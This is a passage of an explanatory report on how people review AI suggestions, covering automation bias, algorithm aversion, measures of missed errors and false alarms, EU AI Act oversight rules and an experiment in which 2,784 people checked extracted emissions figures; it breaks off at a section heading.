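# How people review AI suggestions: experiments on acceptance, correction and missed errors

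## What it means for a person to review an AI suggestion

Many organisations let an AI system produce a first answer and have a person decide whether to keep it. The answer may be a label on a photograph, a grade for an essay, a diagnosis or a few lines of code. In this report, the answer is called a suggestion, and the person who accepts, flags or changes it is the reviewer. Researchers have studied versions of this arrangement for decades, at first in cockpits and control rooms. They have worried mainly that reviewers will accept wrong suggestions.

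A person reviewing an AI suggestion might see a table of a company's greenhouse gas emissions, with 4,120 tonnes for 2021 and 3,870 tonnes for 2022. Below the table are the 2022 emissions "according to the AI" and the question "Is this value correct?" The reviewer needs no special knowledge, because the right answer is in the table. One experiment presented 2,784 people with extracted emissions figures of this sort.

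If the AI has read the table correctly and gives 3,870, the reviewer can accept the value, or can reject or change it, which is over-correction. If the AI has read the wrong row and gives 4,120, the reviewer can reject the value and catch the error, or can accept it, which is under-correction. A reviewer who catches the error may still fail to repair it, for example by replacing 4,120 with 3,780.

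Over-correction discards a good answer and wastes some of the reviewer's time. Under-correction leaves a wrong figure in the records with a person's approval attached, so whoever uses it next has less reason to check it. A reviewer can easily avoid over-correction alone by accepting every suggestion, or under-correction alone by rejecting every one.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

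Under-correction and over-correction are counts of what reviewers did. Psychologists have several terms for the reasons people under-correct or over-correct, but writers on AI often use these terms loosely.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without weighing contrary evidence enough. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced it to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces both commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when the reviewer accepts 4,120 although the table reads 3,870. In an omission error, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. The emissions screen as described asks about every value, so it leaves no room for an omission error. One could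 occur if the AI marked only the doubtful values for checking and the reviewer passed over a wrong value because it was unmarked.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out that the term "automation bias" makes sense only when the person had access to evidence against the suggestion. If the table were not on the screen, a reviewer who accepted 4,120 would be wrong but not biased. A reviewer who has the table but never looks at it shows weak automation bias, which they compare to negligence. A reviewer who looks, sees 3,870 and still sides with the AI shows the strong form, which they call deference. A count of accepted errors cannot distinguish these two reviewers because they leave identical records. It also cannot distinguish them from someone who looked at the table and misread the row, which might have happened without the AI.

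Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. For example, a reviewer who saw the AI misread a table ten minutes earlier might overrule it when it gives the correct emissions figure of 3,870. As with automation bias, we can't identify algorithm aversion from the behaviour alone, because reviewers sometimes reject a correct answer after misreading the data themselves.

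Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgement. It is clearest when the 2022 row is smudged and the reviewer has to estimate the figure. After seeing the AI's 4,120, the reviewer rejects it and writes 4,050, but without it the estimate might have been 3,900. The reviewer has overruled the AI and still ended up near its figure. Anchoring doesn't require any belief about machines, so an experiment might separate it from automation bias by keeping the number on the screen and deleting the words "according to the AI". Any pull that remained would not be due to automation. In practice the two often occur together. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in medicine automation bias often takes the form of anchoring on a decision aid's list of diagnoses.

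### Where these ideas come from

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a job because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the parts that nobody knew how to automate. Much of what is left is monitoring a machine that nearly always works and stepping in when it doesn't. People are poor at watching for rare events, and they lose practice at the task they are supposed to take over. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is odd to ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Much real review has this difficulty, though the emissions screen avoids it because anyone can compare a number with a table.

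Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested the worry by comparing people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and told them the gauges and map were always right.

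Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. These were seeded errors, meaning the researchers had planted them and knew the right response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct reading was in front of them. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one student followed none.

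The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. When asked afterwards, they guessed that it had announced about 81% of events, but the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their reliance.

The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it. In the NASA report's figures, this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses and students without it 83.68. Students with the aid got about eleven more events right among the 88 where it was right, and about six fewer among the twelve where it was wrong. At those rates, the advantage would have disappeared if the aid had been wrong on roughly one event in five, though this makes the strong assumption that the students would have kept behaving in the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence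 that an aid creates errors people would not make on their own, but no evidence that they were better off without one.

These were students on a simplified task, but professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes another simulation, in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

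I would not apply the rates themselves to desk work. Someone checking a table can usually look again, whereas in the student experiment a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, and the joystick task never stopped.

 

Evidence for the opposite tendency comes from forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose whose forecasts would determine their pay. In one, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and used real application data to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Before choosing, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out. Others saw the results of a statistical model, both sets of results, or neither. Each participant then chose to use either the model's forecasts or their own for ten paid predictions, and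 earned a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

In the business-student task, the model's forecasts correlated with the real outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the human forecasts. In another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had seen how the model performed chose it less often than those who had not, even though 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. In one of the two airline studies, however, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only people who had seen the model do better. Confidence in the business-student model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among participants who had seen no results, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing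 their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found across six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought an algorithm had produced it. This conflicts less with the business-student study than the papers' titles suggest. Participants in that study who had seen no results were also more confident in the model than in themselves, by 3.04 to 2.70. Confidence in the model was lower only among those who had seen it make mistakes.

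It is uncertain how much of this carries over to review, because the participants had to use the model for all ten forecasts or for none, whereas a reviewer can keep nine answers and change the tenth. That freedom seems to matter, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People who review suggestions one at a time are therefore probably less likely to reject them all, though they may still make many needless changes.

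### Why it matters whether people catch the errors

AI developers depend on human review. To produce training data cheaply, a firm can have a model propose labels and pay people to check them, a practice called pre-annotation. If the checkers approve wrong labels, the next model learns the previous model's mistakes from data that people have supposedly checked. People also rate the outputs of language models, and developers use the ratings to train and evaluate the models. If a rater misses an error, the faulty answer counts as a good one in both training and evaluation.

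Human review is also a safety measure, often the first one people mention. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that automation bias can erode a user's meaningful control of an AI system. If they are right, giving a person the final decision can provide less protection than it appears to.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias, particularly where the system gives recommendations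 for human decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this applies yet. The original timetable, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set a general start date of 2 August 2026 and a later date of 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August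 2028 for those inside regulated products.

The duty may do little when it takes effect. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, when a system's design and the setting in which people use it both contribute to the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. Awareness is also a modest requirement. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong, yet followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 does not specify what share of wrong outputs an overseer has to catch.

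## How acceptance, under-correction and over-correction are measured

Setting a minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Ordinary review records usually show only what the reviewer accepted and rejected, so a missed error looks like any other accepted suggestion. Experimenters therefore use items whose right answers they already know, or insert errors deliberately. They can then sort decisions into four groups, according to whether the suggestion was right or wrong and whether the reviewer accepted or rejected it.

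| | The suggestion is right | The suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Under-correction (a missed error) |
| **The reviewer rejects it** | Over-correction (a false alarm) | Caught error |

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment with the emissions tables, divide each kind of mistake by the number of suggestions on which the reviewer could have made it:

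- under-correction rate, u = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions
- over-correction rate, o = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions
- accuracy = (right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions rejected) ÷ all suggestions

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong. If the reviewer's under-correction rate (u) is 0.40 and over-correction rate (o) is 0.10, they accept 20 of the 50 wrong suggestions and reject 95 of the 950 right ones.

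The acceptance rate is then 87.5%, since the reviewer accepts 855 right suggestions and 20 wrong ones. Someone who rejected one suggestion in eight at random would have the same acceptance rate and miss about 44 of the 50 errors. A manager who sees only the acceptance rate can't distinguish these two people. Rechecking accepted items would help, but the manager would have to recheck many of them, because only 20 of the 875 are wrong and a random sample of 100 would contain about two errors.

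Accuracy can be even more misleading. The invented reviewer handles 88.5% of suggestions correctly, while a person who accepts everything without looking scores 95% and misses every error. Accuracy also depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. Beck and colleagues scored their participants on seven tables, four of them with a wrong suggestion. On those tables, the invented reviewer would score 73% and the person who accepts everything 43%, though neither has changed how they work. Some studies avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for correct and wrong suggestions, which gives 1 − o and 1 − u.

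Agreement between reviewers is a common measure of quality in data labelling, because two people who independently choose the same label are probably both right. This reasoning fails when both have seen the same suggestion, since two people who accept every suggestion agree perfectly, even on the errors. Beck and colleagues warn that studies reporting high quality from pre-annotation often rely on this kind of agreement. They also cite earlier work in which errors from pre-annotation were more systematic, while errors from labelling from scratch were closer to random. A majority vote among more reviewers can correct random errors, but not an error they all accepted from the same suggestion.

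### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose the AI is wrong on a share e of its suggestions. Without review, e is also the final error rate. With review, the final errors consist of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepted and right suggestions that the reviewer spoiled:

error rate after review = e·u + (1 − e)·o

Review lowers total error only if this is smaller than e. Subtracting e·u from both sides turns the condition into (1 − e)·o < e·(1 − u), which means that the reviewer must repair more errors than they introduce. Solving for e gives the break-even point:

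e > o ÷ (1 − u + o)

For the invented reviewer, the break-even AI error rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 14.3%. If the AI is wrong on 30% of suggestions, review cuts the error rate to 19%. If the AI is wrong on 5%, review raises the error rate to 11.5%, because in every 1,000 suggestions the reviewer repairs 30 errors but makes 95 new ones by rejecting 10% of the 950 right suggestions. To break even when the AI is wrong on 5% of suggestions, a reviewer who still missed 40% of errors would have to reject no more than about 3% of right suggestions.

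The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong suggestion always replaces it with the right answer. This holds for a yes-or-no label, where only one other answer is possible, but a reviewer can reject a wrong emissions figure and still enter another wrong one. If the reviewer correctly repairs only a share r of the errors they catch, the break-even point becomes o ÷ (r·(1 − u) + o). With r = 0.8, it rises from 14.3% to 17.2%. The formula also treats u and o as fixed, although people may well review differently when errors are rare.

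If a rejection only triggers a second look, and the second look is always right, the 95 false alarms add no errors, the 30 caught errors are corrected, and only the 20 missed errors remain. The final error rate is then e·u, or 2%, and review helps whenever the reviewer catches any errors. Over-correction wastes time instead of reducing accuracy, since 95 of the 125 second looks are unnecessary. Review still helps in this example if the second look is sometimes wrong, as long as that happens on fewer than 24% of the items sent to it.

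If a missed error does k times as much harm as a false alarm, review reduces total harm when e exceeds o ÷ (k·(1 − u) + o). For k = 10, the break-even point is 1.6%. Giving missed errors more weight suits a screening test, where a false alarm means another scan and a missed error means an untreated tumour. It does not suit the emissions table if a rejection is final, because a wrong figure then does the same harm whether the AI supplied it or the reviewer typed it over a correct one.

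None of this has yet counted the reviewer's time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes it in a rule for single fields on a document. If the AI has a probability q of being right, an error costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewed field still has a probability r_H of being wrong, then review is worthwhile only when

q < 1 − r_H − c/L

Suppose an error costs $50, a review costs $1, and 3% of reviewed fields are still wrong. Review then pays only for fields where the AI's chance of being right is below 95%. The cut-off would be higher for a bank account number than for a memo line, because an error in the account number costs far more. The error rate after review, r_H, equals e·u + (1 − e)·o, so it depends on the quality of the suggestions as well as on the reviewer. A firm would therefore have to estimate it on items like those it plans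 to send for review.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case where looking up one line of a financial statement takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every line saves time only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. When the experimenters gave these figures to a language model acting as the reviewer, it checked either everything or nothing in nearly every review, and it switched between the two close to the break-even rate. This result isn't evidence that people do the same.

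### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

One reviewer may miss fewer errors than another because they are better at spotting them, or because they reject more suggestions overall. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people distinguish signal from noise, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for studying how overseers detect AI errors, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to whether people take an AI's advice.

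The theory assumes that each suggestion gives the reviewer some impression of how sound it is. Right suggestions seem sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, so some wrong suggestions seem better than some right ones. The reviewer accepts everything above a cut-off, which is the acceptance threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong suggestions make, measured in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′, pronounced "d-prime". A second quantity, c, describes the threshold:

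d′ = z(share of right suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right suggestions accepted) + z(share of wrong suggestions accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.40) = −0.25. The hypothetical reviewer accepts 90% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is about −0.51. The negative c means the reviewer generally leans towards accepting suggestions. A d′ of zero would mean the reviewer accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often.

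If d′ stays the same and the reviewer loosens their threshold until they accept 95% of right suggestions, they also accept about 54% of wrong ones. The table shows the same reviewer's results on 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, at several thresholds.

| Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Errors missed (of 50) | Right answers spoiled (of 950) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
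| 60% | 10% | 5 | 380 | 38.5% |
| 90% | 40% | 20 | 95 | 11.5% |
| 95% | 54% | 27 | 48 | 7.5% |
| 99% | 79% | 39 | 10 | 4.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |

As the reviewer becomes more lenient, the total error rate falls but the number of missed errors rises. Rewarding overall accuracy would therefore encourage this reviewer to miss more errors. The threshold that minimizes total error gives a rate of 4.7%, barely better than no review, and the reviewer then catches only about one error in eight. Telling the reviewer to be more careful or more trusting can't improve on this rate, because such instructions change only the threshold. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 could bring the error rate down to about 2.1%.

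Reviewers can get better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones only if they have better evidence or use it better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists obstacles such as badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training.

Experiments have found that people's decision thresholds can shift without a significant change in discrimination. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy and discrimination (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme, especially when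 the recommendation came with an explanation. This threshold is for reporting a theme, not for accepting advice, so the shift is not a direct measure of under-correction. The lower threshold was also not necessarily worse, since people working alone were reluctant to report a theme.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which is closer to the reviewer's situation, adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference easily explained by chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. If right advice is more common than wrong advice, people can raise a combined score like this one by following all advice a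 little more often.

Using d′ and c raises three problems. First, researchers don't all count the same event as a "hit". Berger and colleagues count the acceptance of right advice, whereas a study of error detection may count the rejection of wrong advice. The value of d′ is the same either way, but c changes sign, so a reviewer described as "liberal" in one paper may be "conservative" in another. Second, d′ has no finite value for someone who catches every wrong suggestion or none, and each participant in the emissions experiment had only four wrong suggestions among the scored items. Third, the theory assumes that the reviewer considers every suggestion in the same way. Someone who checks 60% of items perfectly and accepts the rest unchecked also has an under-correction rate of 40%, with no over-correction. The remedy would be to get that person to check more items, since they already recognise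 errors when they look.

### Measures that use the reviewer's own answer

In much of the research, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer, rather than only accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Psychologists developed this procedure to study advice between people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this kind of sequence.

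In a hypothetical experiment, someone labels 100 photographs as one of two bird species. They get 70 right before seeing the AI's labels, and the AI gets 80 right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person's first answer right** | 58 | 12 |
| **Person's first answer wrong** | 22 | 8 |

The person and the AI disagree on 34 photographs. Suppose the person then switches to the AI's label on 14 of these, 11 where the AI is right and 3 where it is wrong, and changes nothing else. The person finishes with 78 correct labels.

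The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, here 80%. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this figure doesn't separate people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. Here, 66 of the 80 answers matched before the person saw any advice. The switch fraction excludes these matches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer, here 14 of 34, or 41%. It measures the AI's influence, but not whether that influence improved the answers.

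When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of advice of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and one means that they adopted it completely. In the example of the smudged emissions figure, the person moved from 3,900 to 4,050 after seeing the AI's 4,120, which gives a weight of 0.68. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first answer. A person who moves from 4,110 to 4,130 after seeing 4,120 gets a weight of 2, though they may only have taken a second look at the page. Logg and colleagues, in their work on algorithm appreciation, dealt with this by setting values below zero to zero and values above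 one to one, and the financial-literacy study did the same.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, wanted a measure of whether people switch at the right times. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

- relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right
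- relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

The bird labeller's two ratios are 11/22 (50%) and 9/12 (75%). A perfect score is 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues report the ratios as a pair because a person could score 100% on one by always switching and on the other by never switching.

The researchers tested the measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its classification, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant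 increase, while relative self-reliance changed little, to 69.5%.

Without the highlighted words, people followed 29.6% of right advice and 28.1% of wrong advice, a d′ of roughly 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% of wrong advice that people refused as a sign that they could recognise it, but this looks doubtful because people refused right advice almost as often. The high self-reliance in this group mostly reflects a reluctance to change one's mind. With the highlighted words, people followed 38.9% of right advice and 30.6% of wrong advice, a d′ of about 0.23, so the explanations may have helped them slightly in telling right advice from wrong. On their own, participants were right only about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so it would be surprising if they had been good at judging someone else's answer.

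Berger and colleagues use the same two ratios in their signal detection analysis, and conclude from ten pooled datasets that people discriminate too poorly between right and wrong advice and take too little advice. Their rates cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice, so they differ from u and o even though the formula for d′ is the same. The bird labeller accepts 3 of 12 wrong labels (25%) by their count, but 11 of 20 (55%) by the plain under-correction rate. Someone comparing the two figures across papers might think they described different people.

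Researchers have not agreed on one way of counting. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, in which any acceptance of a wrong suggestion is over-reliance. Ten used the two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that sorts outcomes by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The eight photographs that both the person and the AI got wrong count as over-reliance in the traditional view but are excluded from the two ratios. Accuracy was still the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies. It is probably even more common in the field as a whole, because the review excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

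### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

The bird labeller got 78 right and would have got 80 by copying the AI every time, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. Yet they accepted 11 of the AI's 20 errors, which the traditional view calls over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this contradiction comes from a muddled definition of reliance, and that several well-known experiments have the same problem.

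Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. This is the switch fraction, and it does not measure whether any single switch was wise. To find the appropriate level of reliance, they imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, draws the right conclusions from it and picks whichever answer is more likely to be correct. A person over-relies if they side with the AI more often than this ideal would, and under-relies if they do so less often.

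If the photographs contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker would side with the AI on 22 of the 34 disputed photographs (65%) and finish with 92 right. Both answers are wrong on the other eight. The bird labeller sided with the AI on 41% of the disputed photographs, so they under-relied on it, despite the errors they accepted.

To measure the resulting loss, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to switch as often as the real person. Fourteen switches, all to right answers, would give 84 correct. The fall from 92 to 84 is the loss from misplaced reliance, because the person switched too seldom. The fall from 84 to the actual 78 is the loss from poor discrimination, because some of the switches were on the wrong photographs. Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the most that combining the two sources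 could have added over the better one alone, here 92 − 80 = 12. The bird labeller lost 8/12 through misplaced reliance and 6/12 through poor discrimination. These add up to more than one because the labeller's score of 78 was below the AI's own score of 80.

Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, and suspected that explanations were making them over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did rely on the AI more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning against trusting the AI would have done little to help.

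The method depends heavily on how well the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know each case. Guo and colleagues treated every case as unique and its answer as known for their main results, which gives the ideal an unfair advantage and can make real people's discrimination look worse than it is. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together, which errs in the other direction. Their framework can also identify uninformative experiments. In a hotel-review study by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little by consulting them, so nobody could have expected the combination to beat the AI.

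All the measures that start from a first answer share a practical weakness, because most reviewers see the suggestion straight away and never give a first answer. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and people who have worked through an item may notice more, so the two-step procedure could make reviewers look more independent than they are at work. The evidence is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, either with the AI's prediction in view from the start or after making their own, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think that conclusion needs another look, because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups.

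Reviews of long texts are even harder to measure. A reviewer of an AI-written report may keep its argument, delete two sentences and correct a date, and it is unclear whether that counts as accepting the report. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's wording remains in the final version, sentence by sentence if necessary, and tracking whether people check the sources. The amount of remaining text measures only adoption. To find missed errors, someone still has to establish which of the remaining sentences are wrong.

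### Why an unaided baseline is needed

The bird labeller accepted 11 of the AI's 20 wrong labels. On eight of those 11 photographs, they had already chosen the same wrong label before seeing the AI's answer. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one only three times. An experimenter who skipped the first round would see an under-correction rate of 55% and might attribute all of it to deference, when most of it came from photographs that the labeller found hard.

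Schemmer and colleagues give this as their main reason for recording a first answer. They see an ethical difference between a person whom the AI "convinced" of something wrong and one who could not have solved the problem alone. The difference also matters in practice, because warnings about automation bias might help someone who defers to the AI, but someone who can't tell the two species apart needs training or a clearer photograph.

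How hard the errors are to spot can affect results more than any other factor. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of errors that looked like typing slips, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Everyone in that experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell from these figures whether participants missed errors because they deferred to the AI or because they misunderstood the rules.

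A separate group that works on the same items without suggestions can show how often people make errors unaided, without changing what the reviewers do. Skitka's flight simulator experiment included such a group. Its students missed very few of the events that the aid failed to announce to the other students, so difficulty could explain very little of what the aided students missed.

Berger and colleagues use unaided groups to estimate how often people would have switched in experiments that never asked for a first answer. Suppose that 40% of an unaided group choose the wrong label that the AI would have suggested, and that 55% of the aided group choose it. Of every 100 people, 60 would have disagreed with the suggestion and it moved 15 of them, so the estimated rate of switching to wrong advice is 15/60, or 25%. These are the bird labeller's proportions, and the labeller also switched to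 wrong advice in 25% of the cases where their first answer was right. Group averages can't be used to identify which individuals changed their minds, and anyone the suggestion pushed away from the wrong label cancels out someone it pushed toward it.

The comparison takes more care when an item has many possible wrong answers. An unaided person who misreads an emissions table might write down any of a dozen wrong figures, and few would choose the same one as the AI. Suppose 30% of unaided people give a wrong figure but only 5% give the AI's, while 40% of reviewers accept the AI's wrong figure and the rest answer correctly. The suggestion has then added 10 percentage points to the error rate and 35 to the share of people making that particular error. The 10 points matter more to someone using a single record, but the 35 may matter more to someone training a model on thousands of records, because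 the errors are now biased in the same direction.

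## An experiment with 2,784 people checking extracted emissions figures

Beck and colleagues based the emissions experiment on an idea from survey research called dependent verification. When someone describes their occupation in a survey as "I drive a van for a bakery", a coder has to turn the answer into a standard occupation code. To check the code, the survey organisation can show a second coder both the answer and the first coder's code and ask whether the code is right. The verification is called dependent because the second coder sees the first coder's result before judging it.

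Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report experiments in which people who checked work in this way missed at least half of the coding errors. When people checked lists of the homes in an area, they added only 81% of the missing homes. The usual remedy is independent verification, in which the second person does the job without seeing the first result. It finds more errors, but it costs more and is harder to organise, and the second person makes mistakes too.

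In survey work, the first result usually comes from another person, so people probably miss errors in each other's work as well as in a machine's. The emissions experiment can't show how much the word "AI" adds to this tendency, because no group in it believed a person had supplied the values.

Lyberg and colleagues explain the missed errors with four principles from social psychology, which Beck and colleagues apply to AI suggestions:

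- People try to save mental effort, and it is easier to accept an answer than to check it.
- They rely on shortcuts, such as judging a source by its first few answers.
- Their liking for a source, or their trust in it, can override their reasoning.
- They expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume there is a reason even for an answer that looks odd.

Beck and colleagues then registered four hypotheses in advance, so that they could not change their predictions to suit the results. They predicted that reviewers would make fewer corrections if correcting took more work, just as survey respondents learn to answer "no" when every "yes" leads to follow-up questions. They also predicted, without specifying a direction, that three right or three wrong suggestions at the start would affect later reviewing, and that attitudes towards AI would affect accuracy and the number of corrections.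 Finally, they predicted that a bonus would improve accuracy, although earlier studies of paying online workers for performance had produced mixed results. They did not form a hypothesis from the principle about expecting logic, because the experiment could not measure what participants expected of the system.

### How the experiment worked

After three screens of instructions and two worked examples, each participant checked values against ten tables from company reports, one at a time. One screen showed 533 as a company's "Scope 3" emissions for 2020. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions along its value chain. Rules at the bottom of the screen explained which figures counted. For example, a value had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount rather than a percentage.

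The researchers wrote the values by hand, rather than having an AI produce them during the experiment, so they could decide which were wrong and in what way. They modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made when extracting emissions data. Some wrong values belonged to a different year or scope. Others contained a slip, such as two swapped digits, or broke one of the rules for what counts. Experts had already established the right answers.

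Every participant started with the same three tables. The suggestions for these were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The seven scored tables followed in random order, and four of them had a wrong suggestion. Each participant therefore saw either four or seven wrong suggestions out of ten, far more than most organisations would tolerate from an AI system.

The researchers also required half of the participants to type the correct value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the rest only had to mark the error. Separately, they offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%. Combined with the early errors, these two variations made eight groups, to which the researchers assigned people at random.

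The researchers first surveyed 3,187 US residents about their attitudes to AI and automation, using six questions answered on a seven-point scale. They recruited the respondents through Prolific, a website where people do tasks for pay. A week later they invited the respondents to check emissions tables, presenting this as an unrelated job so that the survey would not influence their answers. Fewer took part than the researchers had expected (1,230, or 39%), so they recruited another 1,554 people whose attitudes they had not measured. Participants received £1.95 for the checking task and spent about nine minutes on the ten tables, judging by the average time per screen.

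### Which errors people caught

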